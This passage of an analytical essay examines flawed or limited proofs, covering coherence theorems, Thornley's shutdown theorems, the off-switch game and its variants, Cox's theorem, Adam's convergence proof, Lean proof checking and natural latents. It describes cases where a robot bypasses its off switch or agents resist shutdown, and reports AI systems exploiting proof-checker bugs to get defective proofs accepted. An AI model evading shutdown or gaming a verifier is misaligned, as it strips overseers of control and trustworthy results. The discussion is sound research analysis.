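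The commenter also thought Thornley was reading people too strictly, because nobody can fit every condition of a theorem into one English sentence, and a summary isn't false just because it leaves some out. But the commenter agreed that readers may fairly complain when a summary omits an important condition that limits where the theorem applies. By the end of the exchange, the two largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the field had made a serious mistake.

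Another commenter objected that "coherence theorem" had always been a loose term for any result of the form "if you aren't harming your own interests in sense X, you have property Y", and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously qualifies. Thornley answered that however people fill in X and Y, the result will be either a theorem that doesn't exist or one that doesn't support the argument. He seems to be right. A loose term can label a family of results, but a premise has to be specific enough to support its conclusion, and every specific version available either assumes completeness or concludes less than the argument needs.

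The dispute began years before Thornley joined it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists an older post by Rohin Shah arguing that coherence arguments don't entail goal-directed behaviour, and one by Katja Grace arguing that they imply a force towards it. Grace's claim is weaker than the one Thornley attacked, and the lack of a theorem undermines it less.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a theorem instead of defending the old claim. It assumes that an agent moves from state to state over a fixed number of steps, that each action has exactly one possible result, and that only the final state has any value. Under these assumptions, some policies can't be optimal for any assignment of values to the final states, except one that gives every final state the same value.

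Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and its policy is to always stay where it is. If it starts in state S, it ends in S, although it could have ended anywhere. If this policy is the best one, no final state is worth more than S. The same holds for every other starting state, so all the final states must be equally valuable.

The argument for the general case works backwards from the final states. An earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it. Suppose at some step the agent chooses state A over state B from one starting point, but B over A from another. If both choices are the best available, A and B are each worth at least as much as the other, so they are equal, and so are the final states they lead to. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the only assignment of values left is the trivial one, in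 which they are all equal.

Wentworth and Lorell also check which of their assumptions matter. The theorem needs value to lie only at the end, because if earlier states could also have value, every policy would be best for some choice of values. The proof also fails completely if the agent is unsure which state it is in. This is a severe restriction, because the original claim was about expected utility, which only matters under uncertainty. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* is similarly limited to simple notions of coherence in a simple setting.

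Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also assumes completeness, because it assigns numerical values to final states. An agent with preferential gaps between all the states would lose nothing by staying put. Wentworth and Lorell would answer that coherence is about revealed preferences, which an observer can infer from an agent's choices and which every agent has. But the agent in their theorem remembers only its current state, while Thornley's agent has to remember what it turned down. The state could include this memory, but if it recorded the agent's whole history, two different starting points could never lead to the same later state. No inconsistency could then arise, and the theorem would exclude no policy. How much the theorem excludes therefore depends on which differences between states we count, and Wentworth and Lorell do insist that coherence is always relative to utility over something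 specific.

Thornley and others have since treated incomplete preferences as something a designer might want. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some "innocuous-seeming conditions" will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. A designer who wants to avoid this has a reason to drop one of the conditions. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley proposes training agents that are neutral about when they get shut down. They would have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer making $2 before a Monday shutdown to making $1 before a Monday shutdown, but it would have no preference between either of these and any future in which it is shut down on Tuesday.

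*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for dropping continuity too, which is what "non-Archimedean" refers to. It combines this with an older proposal that an AI system should be uncertain about what people want.

### The off-switch game

The older proposal comes from a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. If the action doesn't happen, the outcome is worth 0.

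The main theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the human allows the robot's action whenever it is good for her and stops it whenever it is bad. Waiting for her decision is then never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a faultless human, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

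Now drop the assumption that the human is faultless, and let her make the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 10 = 6-10e.$$

This falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4. More generally, let *G* be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit in that case, and let *L* be the probability that it is bad times its average harm. Here *G* = 6 and *L* = 4. If *G* is larger than *L*, so that acting beats doing nothing, the robot should defer only when

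$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the smaller *L* is, and the fewer human errors are needed to make deferring not worthwhile. A robot that is certain the action is good has *L* = 0 and gains nothing by deferring, even to a faultless human.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which this limit is very low. A robot assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. She therefore has a 90% chance of liking the hotel, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance of disliking it, with an average value of −5. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. With *G* = 40.5 and *L* = 0.5, Rob should book without asking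 if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. Alice might give a misleading answer because she mishears the question, lies or deceives herself about what she wants. Neth notes that making Rob more confident can produce a similar case for any error rate above zero.

None of this contradicts the original paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the rational human a strong assumption, and they give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also study a human who makes mistakes, but their human errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she allows an action worth *U* to her is

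$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)},$$

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 5, she makes the wrong choice about 45% of the time when the stakes are 1 but only 12% of the time when they are 10. A constant error rate, as in Neth's example, is harsher on deference when the stakes are high. Nobody has a single right model of human error here. A person might be most careful about large decisions, or might understand them least.

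Neth objects to a stronger claim that others have based on the game. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, presented the result as a step towards "provably beneficial AI". The result was attractive because an uncertain robot would always defer, so designers wouldn't have to write down human preferences correctly. But once humans can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, and Neth thinks these are presumably as hard to get right as the preferences. This seems to be the most damaging part of his paper, because it leaves designers with much the same problem they started with.

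Neth finds two further assumptions behind the comparison that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw between deferring and learning. They liken their result to a theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, a version of which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good's proof requires that the agent maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly on what it learns. Neth gives reasons to doubt both assumptions for AI systems. Some decision theories reject the independence axiom because they give special weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows one of them may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic system can at best approximate it. An agent that thinks there is any chance it will update wrongly will sometimes do better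 to avoid information.

The comparison fails even for an agent that meets all of Good's conditions. An agent that learns something can still choose any of its original options, but a robot that defers has to do whatever the human decides. If Alice's answers mislead 2% of the time, hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40 to Rob, because he will book whatever she says. Deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40, so Rob can value information and still refuse to defer.

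*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but drops a different assumption, that she knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is in the legacy or modern format. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

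| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human can't tell which code she is approving. Her best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the AI bypasses its off switch by running legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. A designer who reasoned from the original theorem might well have expected the opposite.

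Other authors have dropped more of the original assumptions. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results hold only if asking the human doesn't lower the payoff. The robot would stop asking a faultless human if asking lowered the payoff by more than 4 in the example with +10 and −10, or by more than 0.5 in the hotel example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a human who sometimes errs.

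Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI systems will be safe. Strong assumptions let us prove interesting guarantees, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Weak assumptions cover more systems but don't let us prove much. He grants that some assumptions in between might be "just right", but doubts that we know enough about future AI systems to find them.

### Cox's theorem

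Wentworth and Lorell state most of the assumptions their theorems need, as do Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. But several published versions of Cox's theorem left out an assumption and were false as stated.

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common sense. He used a number to represent how strongly one should believe a statement V given a statement U, and set two conditions. First, the strength of one's belief that V is false should depend only on the strength of one's belief that V is true. Second, one's belief in "V and W" given U should be some function *F* of one's belief in W given both V and U, and one's belief in V given U. For probabilities, *F* is multiplication. The chance that it rains and the match is cancelled is the chance of rain times the chance of a cancellation if it rains. Cox concluded that any measure of belief that meets his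 conditions is probability, perhaps on a different scale.

His proof requires *F* to be associative, like multiplication, so that *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)) = *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*). He showed that this holds for strengths of belief *x*, *y* and *z* that occur together in the right way. But if there are only finitely many possibilities, as with a roll of a die, only finitely many such triples occur, while the proof requires the equation to hold for all numbers in the range.

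Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that the gap matters. He took twelve possibilities with ordinary probabilities and changed some of the conditional beliefs by a tiny amount that depends on a number *δ*. The result still meets Cox's two requirements, and *F* can even be smooth and increasing. But his beliefs force

$$F\big(\tfrac{3}{5}, F(\tfrac{5}{11}, \tfrac{11}{19})\big) = \tfrac{3-\delta}{19} \quad\text{and}\quad F\big(F(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{5}{11}), \tfrac{11}{19}\big) = \tfrac{3}{19}.$$

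With multiplication, both would be 3/19. Since they differ, *F* isn't associative, and no change of scale can turn these beliefs into probabilities.

The mathematician Jeff Paris had noticed the gap in 1994, writing that Cox's proof was "not, perhaps, as rigorous as some pedants might prefer". Halpern at first included Cox among the authors who had overlooked it. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, he conceded that this was wrong, because Cox's 1946 paper does assume that *F* is associative everywhere. Halpern had missed this assumption partly because Cox never listed his assumptions in one place, which also made it easy for later authors to omit it.

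There are several ways to repair the theorem:

- Paris assumes that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of nested events has conditional beliefs as close to them as one likes. This requires infinitely many possibilities.
- One can assume that *F* is associative for all numbers, and add two similar equations for the function that relates belief in a statement to belief in its negation. This works for finite cases, but Halpern finds one of the equations hard to regard as natural.
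- One can add irrelevant events, such as endless tosses of a fair coin, until Paris's condition holds. The agent then needs beliefs about events that nobody wanted to consider.
- One can require the same functions to work across a large family of different situations, each of which may be finite.

Halpern considers all of these rather strong, but he doesn't think they are a reason to give up probability, which has many other justifications. Every version also measures belief with a real number, which implies that of any two events, one is at least as believable as the other. This is the counterpart of completeness for beliefs. Anyone who doubts that an agent must be able to rank an egg against a wedding album can also ask why it must be able to rank every pair of events by how likely they are.

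## Checking a derivation by hand and by machine

Halpern refuted several versions of Cox's theorem with an example that has only twelve possibilities. Looking for a small counterexample like this is the easiest way to check a derivation, and usually the one to try first. The stronger checks, in rough order, are searching numerically for counterexamples, writing out the steps that the author only sketched, giving the proof to hostile readers, and translating it into a form that a proof assistant can check.

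### Small cases, numerical searches and missing steps

Suppose someone claims that *x*² ≥ *x* for every real number *x*, because *x*² − *x* = *x*(*x* − 1) and the factors *x* and *x* − 1 always have the same sign. The claim holds for 2, 3 and −1, but it fails for 1/2, whose square is only 1/4. The best values to try are those where something in the argument changes, such as zero, one, the empty set or the smallest size that the theorem allows. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) uses the claim that *x*² ≥ *x* to demonstrate a set of AI agents that check the proofs in statistics papers.

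Even very good mathematicians overlook such cases. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a top pure mathematics journal into the language of the proof assistant Lean. In seven of the papers, a theorem was false as printed because a condition was missing. For example, one theorem about random polynomials fails for degree 2, and another theorem fails if a certain set is empty. Browning and colleagues consider nearly all of these slips trivial.

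A numerical search can test many more cases than a person can. One of She and Wang's test papers contains the false claim that *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is at most *p*/(4*n*) for every *p* between 0 and 1. The claim fails whenever *p* is below 3/4, so a computer that picks values at random will refute it almost immediately. But a search can easily miss a failure confined to a narrow range. A published paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of drawing random samples, called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem. She and Wang's agents found that one of the theorem's conditions fails when a parameter *β* lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58), a range that a search over whole numbers would miss.

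Examples also can't expose a bad argument for a true conclusion. Another of the test papers states that if *n* numbers all lie between −1 and 1, their sample variance

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

is at most 2. This is true, so no search will refute it. The paper's proof says that *s*² is at most the average of the squares, which is at most 1. For the numbers 1 and −1, however, *s*² is 2 and the average of the squares is 1. To find the mistake, one has to write out each inequality in the proof and test it separately.

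Authors who write out their own steps tend to see what they meant to write, so a proof needs other readers, preferably some who hope it's wrong. Such a reader asks which assumption each step uses and tries to build a case where the step fails. But readers tend to follow the main argument and skim the routine parts. They can also disagree about what they find, as the mathematicians did over the calculus argument with the missing justification.

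### The convergence proof for Adam

Peer reviewers missed a false theorem about Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof that it converges. Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the "loss", a measure of how badly the network performs. The simplest method, gradient descent, moves each parameter downhill in proportion to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss. Adam also divides each move by the square root of *v*, a running average of recent squared gradients.

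According to the theorem, over a long series of rounds, each with its own convex loss (such as a straight line or a bowl), Adam's average loss would approach that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar published a counterexample with a single parameter *x* between −1 and 1. In one version, the loss is 3*x* in the first of every three rounds and −*x* in the other two. The total over three rounds is *x*, so the best fixed choice is −1.

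Suppose Adam uses no momentum and in each round replaces *v* with 0.1*v* + 0.9*g*², where *g* is the gradient. After a few rounds, *v* settles into a cycle. The moves below are in units of the step size, which shrinks slowly over time.

| Loss | Gradient | *v* | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x* | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −*x* | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −*x* | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +1 |
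| Total | | | +0.68 | −1 |

Gradient descent correctly moves toward −1, while Adam moves toward +1, the worst available choice. Adam scales down its step for the one large gradient, but *v* has fallen by the time the small gradients arrive, so it scales their steps down less.

Kingma and Ba's proof works only if √*v* divided by the step size never decreases. In the example, √*v* drops from 2.86 to 1.31 in one round. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the square root of the largest *v* so far, which makes *x* move the right way again.

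The counterexample takes one parameter and a few lines of arithmetic, yet the theorem went unrefuted for about three years. Engineers still had plenty of evidence from real networks that Adam worked. They normally give the old average a weight of 0.999 rather than 0.1, and with that weight Adam moves toward −1 in this example. But Reddi and colleagues proved that even with the usual settings, Adam fails to converge on some convex problem.

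### How often published proofs contain errors

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many published proofs are wrong. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes of every kind in 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and 54% of them were in mathematics or formulas. Most were minor, such as typos in equations. Depending on the venue, between 24% and 36% of papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect the results or mislead readers. In one of these papers, the researchers inferred that two graphs had the same end nodes because a function that pools the nodes' features gave the same result for both, which doesn't follow.

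The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and judged 83% of them genuine. They also planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The checker therefore raises some false alarms and misses many real errors, and the number of mistakes it flags does not measure how often theorems are false.

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used AI to review tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reports error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview. These rates are too uncertain to rely on, because Rivin gives no human-checked accuracy for the system and reports the rate for category theory as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others.

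Errors seem to be common, but many do not invalidate the main result. She and Wang cite three recent corrections to statistics papers, two of which repaired the proof of a true theorem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a review tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI, although the mistakes did not overturn the main conclusions.

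Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss "fixable" proofs, in which experts could easily correct every error without substantial new mathematics. Mathematicians who worked on the classification of finite simple groups believe that its proof, which runs to thousands of pages, contains many errors, all of them fixable. Their confidence depends on a community that knows the area well. A new formal definition of agency has no such community, so a reader has less reason to assume that a gap in a proof about it is harmless.

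### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant removes most of the doubt about whether a conclusion follows. In Lean, the author begins with a formal statement such as

`theorem (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b`

which says that *a*² + *b*² is at least 2*ab* for any real numbers *a* and *b*. (A full Lean file would also give the theorem a name.) The author then supplies a proof. Here, *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* equals (*a* − *b*)², and a square is never negative.

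Authors can write out each step or use "tactics", programs that search for the missing steps. An AI system can also write the whole proof. None of these has to be trustworthy, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against fixed rules and should reject it if it contains a mistake.

A reader still has to look at what the proof relies on:

- **Axioms.** Lean has three standard ones. They let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as a single object. An author can add others, including the very theorem that needs proving.
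- **Placeholders.** The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean issues a warning but lets the author carry on, so that people can work on one part of a proof at a time.
- **Hypotheses.** An author who relies on an unproved lemma can make it a condition of the theorem. Lean then verifies only that the conclusion holds if the lemma does.

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any leftover `sorry`. Unproved hypotheses don't appear in the list, because they are part of the theorem's statement. She and Wang therefore label a theorem with such a hypothesis "verified conditionally" and name the hypothesis for a person to check.

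Formalising one statistics paper can take an expert weeks, so people are trying to automate it. She and Wang tested their agents on the uncorrected versions of three published papers with known errors, without giving them access to the corrections. The agents found the known error in all three. She and Wang chose these papers because they had been corrected, so the test shows that the agents can find real errors but not how common such errors are.

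The kernel can also have bugs. According to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), AI systems have found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers and exploited them to get defective proofs accepted, but a formalised proof is still much more likely to be correct than a long and novel informal one. Anyone still worried can run the proof through a different checker or on another machine.

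### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A bigger risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was wrong, and no number satisfied it. The theorem was then trivially true, because any claim is true of every member of an empty set.

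Experts still make this kind of mistake. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 formal statements by hand, and mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each one in depth. An audit by AI systems then found mistakes in the statements for 11 of the papers. Automatic translation can be worse. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a leading translation model with a published accuracy of 97% scored 67% when a Lean expert judged its output. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), which reviews a popular set of test problems, lists typical faults: leaving out part of the claim, adding a helpful assumption, or proving something for non-negative numbers when the original was about all real numbers.

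The order of words like "every" and "some" also matters. She and Wang give the example of a claim that some constant *C* makes a quantity at most *C*/*n* for every *n*. If the formal version lets *C* depend on *n*, the claim becomes easy to prove but puts almost no limit on the quantity.

To catch errors in a definition, people test it on cases where they know the answer. For example, a definition of "prime" should include 7 and exclude 8. The small cases that help to check a proof by hand are useful here too, but passing them is evidence that the definition is right, not proof.

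A machine-checked proof may also differ from the proof on paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI system a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and a wrong proof of it. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked the system to write this argument in Lean. The system instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof even though the written one was wrong.

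Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result uses five. They argue that the Lean code supports the final theorem but doesn't verify every lemma in the paper. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

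### Gödel's ontological argument

Even if the formal statement says exactly what its author meant, its assumptions may be false. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote an argument for the existence of God that shows this well. The usual version is by Dana Scott, another logician. It takes the idea of a "positive" property as basic and makes five assumptions:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
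- Anything that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
- Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

An essence of a thing is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something.

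Every positive property could belong to something. If one couldn't, it would trivially imply every property, including its own negation, and both would be positive. So there could be a God-like being. Such a being would have only positive properties, because if it had one that wasn't positive, the negation would be positive and it would have that too. Any other God-like being would necessarily share all these properties, so being God-like is its essence. It would also have necessary existence, so if a God-like being exists, one exists necessarily. In a suitable logic of possibility and necessity, the possibility of such a being then implies that one necessarily exists.

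Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo verified Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument by machine and found that Gödel's own axioms were inconsistent. The definition of essence in Gödel's manuscript does not require a thing to have the property that is its essence. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so that property trivially implies every property, and under Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. Necessary existence would then require something to be different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But under the axioms, necessary existence is a positive property, and every positive property could belong to something. Scott added the missing requirement to the definition, which removes this contradiction.

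Consistent axioms can still have consequences that are hard to accept. The machine work confirmed the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel's objection that Scott's axioms make every truth necessary. Suppose it is raining. The God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining. Its essence implies all its properties, so it is raining in any possible situation with a God-like being. Since such a being necessarily exists, it is necessarily raining. Most people think it might not have rained today, and they can take this as a reason to reject one of the axioms or to deny that "being such that it is raining" is a property of the relevant kind.

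The checked proof shows that anyone who accepts Scott's axioms, definitions and background logic must accept the conclusion. It doesn't settle whether God exists, since a person can still deny the conclusion by rejecting at least one of them. This is still progress, because people no longer need to argue about the derivation and can argue about what "positive" means and whether the axioms are true.

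### The dispute over formal correctness

Philosophers disagree about how formal checking relates to the value of an ordinary proof. The Standard View ties a proof's correctness to the possibility of a formal proof. This would explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct, since they would all be recognising signs that a formal proof is possible. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who defends this view, adds that the usual methods of mathematics are robust against small errors, so a proof with a few slips can still lead to a formal one.

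Weatherall and Wolfson argue that being formalisable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. It isn't sufficient because a formally correct proof may establish something trivial, concern structures that nobody has a reason to study, or leave readers with no idea why the theorem is true. DeDeo and Duede quote Avigad, who wrote after an AI system completed the formalisation of a famous result on packing spheres in eight dimensions that the formalisation on its own was "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the result. People had joined the project to understand the mathematics better and to build up libraries for later work.

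The argument that formal correctness isn't necessary is more controversial. Weatherall and Wolfson point out that no single formal system can accommodate every proof that mathematicians value, and that mathematicians rarely settle disputes by formalising the argument. They also cite fruitful errors. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 launched algebraic topology and was full of mistakes. One of them, a false claim about which three-dimensional shapes are spheres, led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied mathematicians for about a century.

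A defender of the Standard View can reply that Poincaré's paper was valuable for its ideas, whereas a proof is specifically meant to justify a theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson partly agree. They grant that an incorrect proof can't justify anything by itself and that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments. But they deny that formalisability is what makes a proof correct. In their view, logic is a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason, and if a logical system failed to capture a proof that mathematicians accepted, logicians would look for a better one.

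This seems right about why mathematicians value proofs, but it offers little help to someone whose derivation has failed. An exploratory formalisation with a broken proof may still introduce a useful concept or a good conjecture, but its author can't cite the proof as a reason to believe the conclusion.

DeDeo and Duede question an assumption both sides share, that we know what it means for a formal proof to correspond to a particular written one. They require the formal statement to represent the original theorem adequately and the formal proof to follow the steps of the original argument. Their example is a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. It multiplies all the numbers up to *N*, adds one, and concludes that the result must be prime because no number from 2 to *N* divides it. That inference is invalid because for *N* = 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean contains a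 correct proof of the theorem, but that doesn't make the faulty one valid.

People can judge whether a formal proof meets these conditions by comparing its structure with that of the written proof, by following how someone translated each step, or by seeing whether each proof helps to explain the other. Any of this evidence could be misleading, so we can be certain of a formal derivation and still be unsure that it vindicates the written proof. DeDeo and Duede think that AI makes the problem more urgent, because there may be no human translator whose reasoning we can follow.

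A reader who only wants to know whether a conclusion follows from a set of definitions can accept any valid formal proof, even one that barely resembles the original. But a reader who wants to reuse the method, or to weaken an assumption and see which steps still hold, needs to know that the written argument works. In both cases, the formal statement must match what the author meant.

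## How a proof about natural latents failed and was replaced

In August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had proved the toy coherence theorem a year earlier, posted a proof of a conjecture that had held up their work for months. About two months later, two readers refuted a step in the proof. This did not disprove the conjecture, and in August 2026 Lorell posted a machine-checked proof of it. Most of this happened in public, so we can see what evidence people had at each stage.

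The conjecture is about latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin when we have seen only the tosses. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's, so that it can translate between the two sets of concepts. They answer that it can when the latents are "natural", a technical term with two versions.

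### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

The first proof appeared in a post by Wentworth and Lorell called *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". A reader of the post suggested an example. The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that two conditions hold, at least approximately:

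- Mediation: once you know the temperature, the mirror tells you nothing more about your skin, and your skin tells you nothing more about the mirror.
- Redundancy: once you have seen the mirror, your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature, and the same holds with the mirror and your skin swapped.

The temperature is then a *stochastic* natural latent, because you still don't know it exactly after looking at both the mirror and your skin. A *deterministic* natural latent is one you can work out almost exactly from either observation alone. Here it would be whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the mirror and your skin divide the temperatures at about the same point. Otherwise you could learn something about the temperature from your skin that you couldn't learn from the mirror.

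To measure how nearly the conditions hold, call the observations *X* and *Y* and the latent Λ. The entropy *H*(Λ | *X*) is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ for someone who already knows *X*. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y* | Λ) is the average number of bits that *X* provides about *Y* when Λ is already known. Each version has three errors:

| | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
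| Mediation | *I*(*X*; *Y* \| Λ) | *I*(*X*; *Y* \| Λ) |
| Redundancy, knowing *X* | *I*(Λ; *Y* \| *X*) | *H*(Λ \| *X*) |
| Redundancy, knowing *Y* | *I*(Λ; *X* \| *Y*) | *H*(Λ \| *Y*) |

A deterministic natural latent is always a stochastic one too, because *Y* can't provide more information about Λ than is still missing once *X* is known. But a stochastic natural latent need not be deterministic. If we attach an unrelated random number to a deterministic latent, we still have a stochastic natural latent, but neither *X* nor *Y* determines the random number.

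The conjecture is that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, some deterministic one exists with errors of a similar size. This is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The values of *X* and *Y* then fall into blocks, *X* and *Y* are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent.

Small errors make the problem much harder. Suppose *X* and *Y* are each 500 rolls of the same biased die. The die's bias is approximately a stochastic natural latent, but the rolls don't determine its later decimal places. If we round the bias off, the two sets of rolls are no longer quite independent given the rounded value. A proof has to show that some good compromise always exists.

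Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because deterministic latents are easier to work with. For example, the earlier forum post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* contains a proof that they are approximately unique. But deterministic latents are less general than stochastic ones unless the conjecture is true.

### A case with two bits

Let *X* and *Y* be fair coin tosses that agree with probability 0.9. Someone who knows *X* still lacks 0.469 bits about *Y*, so each toss provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the other. Here are three possible latents and their stochastic errors in bits:

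| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, knowing *X* | Redundancy, knowing *Y* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of *X* | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Noisy | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.269 |

The constant latent always has the same value, so it is known without seeing either toss, but it explains none of the agreement between *X* and *Y*. The copy explains all of the agreement, but *Y* alone doesn't determine it. For each latent, the deterministic errors equal the stochastic ones. Checking all fifteen ways of grouping the four combinations of *X* and *Y* shows that no function of the two tosses has a lower total deterministic error than the copy.

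The noisy latent matches the two tosses with probability 0.96 when they agree, and is a fair coin toss when they disagree. Its stochastic errors are small, but it is a poor deterministic latent because knowing *X* still leaves 0.423 bits of uncertainty about it. The best deterministic total in this case is about 1.75 times what a stochastic latent can achieve. The conjecture implies that this ratio has a single upper limit for all pairs of variables.

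### The bounty and the first proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that, if the stochastic errors were each at most *ε*, the deterministic errors could be kept to roughly *ε*. They said 2*ε* or 3*ε* would be fine. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. Nobody claimed the bounty, and on 22 August they closed it with a proof of their own.

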